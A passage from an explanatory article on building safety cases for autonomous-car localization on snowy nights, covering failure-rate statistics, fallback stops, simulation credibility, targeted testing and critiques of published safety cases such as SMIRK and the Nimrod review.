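| 0.1% | One in 9,500 hours |
| 1% | One in 1,000 hours |
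| 10% | One in 100 hours |

Snow can easily be a common cause of failures. A snowbank can both hide the kerb from the segmenter and make the lidar's map obsolete. Snow also makes roads slippery, and when the wheels spin, the wheel sensors overestimate the distance travelled.

The developer can choose sensors that fail for different reasons than the segmenter does. Satellite positioning, for instance, needs neither light nor visible kerbs, and inertial sensors do not depend on tyre grip. But the developer still has to measure β, the fraction of segmentation failures that get past both checks. To show at 95% confidence that β is below 1%, engineers need about 300 segmentation failures, none of which got past both checks. At one failure every ten hours, collecting them takes 3,000 hours, or 120,000 km of driving on snowy nights. Engineers can provoke failures more quickly by covering the lens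 or loading an old map, but then they test only the causes they have thought of.

### Slowing down, stopping or not driving

When a check detects a bad pose, the car needs a fallback. The EU regulation allows the car to slow down temporarily. If the system can no longer drive, it must stop the car in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The car still has to steer while it stops, and it may have to rely on its last good pose and its measured motion.

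The table shows how far the car travels while braking and the sideways error that builds up if the heading is wrong by half a degree the whole time.

| Initial speed and braking | Stopping distance | Added sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, 4 m/s² | 24 m | 0.21 m |
| 50 km/h, 2 m/s² on snow | 48 m | 0.42 m |
| 30 km/h, 2 m/s² on snow | 17 m | 0.15 m |

A heading error within Ford's limit can therefore take the car beyond the sideways limit during a stop on snow. Slowing to 30 km/h when the snow begins prevents this in the example, if the car's position was accurate at the start. Slowing also reduces motion blur, which may help the segmenter. On a faster road, though, a slow car is more likely to be hit from behind.

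Stopping carries a similar risk, because other drivers may not see a stationary car in the dark or may be unable to brake for it. Suppose one stop in 100,000 leads to a death. If the monitor causes one unnecessary stop every 100 hours, these stops alone cause one death per 10 million hours, which is the entire indicative EU allowance. A more sensitive monitor can therefore make the car less safe. Bad weather can also stop many cars at the same time, as happened to several Waymo taxis in the San Francisco rain, and stranded cars can block snowploughs and ambulances.

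A developer can avoid most of these problems by excluding snowy nights from the operational design domain. The car then has to detect darkness and snow, which is easier than detecting a wrong pose. The best detectors that Keser and colleagues tested missed few of ACDC's snow images. But snow can lie beside the road for weeks after the sky has cleared, so the operator needs cameras or road reports that show snow on the ground, as well as a sensor for falling snow.

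Some cars will still be on the road when snow arrives unexpectedly. If snowy nights account for 1% of driving and forecasts keep cars off the road in nine cases out of ten, 0.1% of driving will still take place on snowy nights. For these conditions, the developer has to show only that a car can travel a short distance at low speed to a safe place, which is much easier than justifying a whole night of normal service.

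### Simulation and targeted tests

Simulation can cheaply supply millions of kilometres of driving in snow, but the results count only if the simulator is credible. The EU regulation bases credibility on five properties: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how much training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions. The credibility assessment then defines the uses for which the simulation can support approval.

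Synthetic images are accurate enough for testing a segmenter if the network makes the same errors on them as on real images. An image that looks convincing to a person may lack the sensor noise or headlight glare that causes the network's errors. LiDSeg scored much lower on real fog than on artificial fog, although the two sets of images showed different streets. A safety case based on the artificial images could therefore have greatly overestimated its performance in real fog.

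Synthetic night images have been useful for training, for example in SFD2, but this does not show that they are suitable for testing, because a network can learn from images that don't produce the same failure rate as real ones. Engineers could check the failure rate for ordinary nights with ACDC, which pairs night photographs with clear-day ones. They could artificially darken the daytime photographs, segment both these and the real night photographs, and compare the errors for each class. They would have to allow for differences between the paired images, such as parked cars. Repeating the check for snow after dark would require real photographs of snowy nights.

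Simulating more distance can't make up for a cause of failure that the simulator leaves out. If wet snow on the lens causes one failure per 10,000 km and the simulator doesn't model it, a million simulated kilometres without a failure provide no evidence about that risk. Simulation is more useful for finding dangerous combinations of conditions, such as a white verge beside a road with few lamps, which engineers can then reproduce on a test track or look for on real roads.

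Targeted tests can also reduce the distance needed. Suppose all failures occur on roads without visible kerbs or nearby buildings, and these roads make up 10% of snowy-night driving. To limit failures to one per 10,000 km overall, the developer has to show fewer than one per 1,000 km on these roads, which takes 3,000 km of testing instead of 30,000. This calculation assumes that no failures occur on other roads, so some random testing there is still necessary.

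### Published safety cases and their critics

Complete safety cases for learned perception are rarely public. *Ergo, SMIRK Is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides one, applying AMLAS to the pedestrian detector of an emergency-braking system. The team released the software along with the argument, so other researchers can trace each requirement to data and tests. They deliberately chose a very limited operational design domain, and the system runs in a simulator. Their work therefore shows that engineers can complete such an argument for a neural network, but it provides no evidence about real streets at night.

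Waymo and the driverless-truck company Aurora have published the frameworks of their safety cases, but not all the evidence behind them. An outsider can see which claims the companies consider necessary, but can't check, for instance, how many snowy nights of data support a claim about perception.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that confirms it. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise and missed serious dangers. A robotaxi company could likewise assume that its cars will be safe in their first winter because they have driven millions of miles without incident in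 other seasons.

Independent reviewers can counter this bias by trying to refute each claim with test data the developers have never seen. Under the EU regulation, the approval authority assesses the manufacturer's argument through targeted spot checks and tests, while the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life. For each event, such as a collision or an emergency stop, the regulation requires cars to record the reason, time, GPS position and software version. It does not require them to record the camera images, the segmenter's labels or the car's estimated pose, so the data give investigators only limited help with localization.
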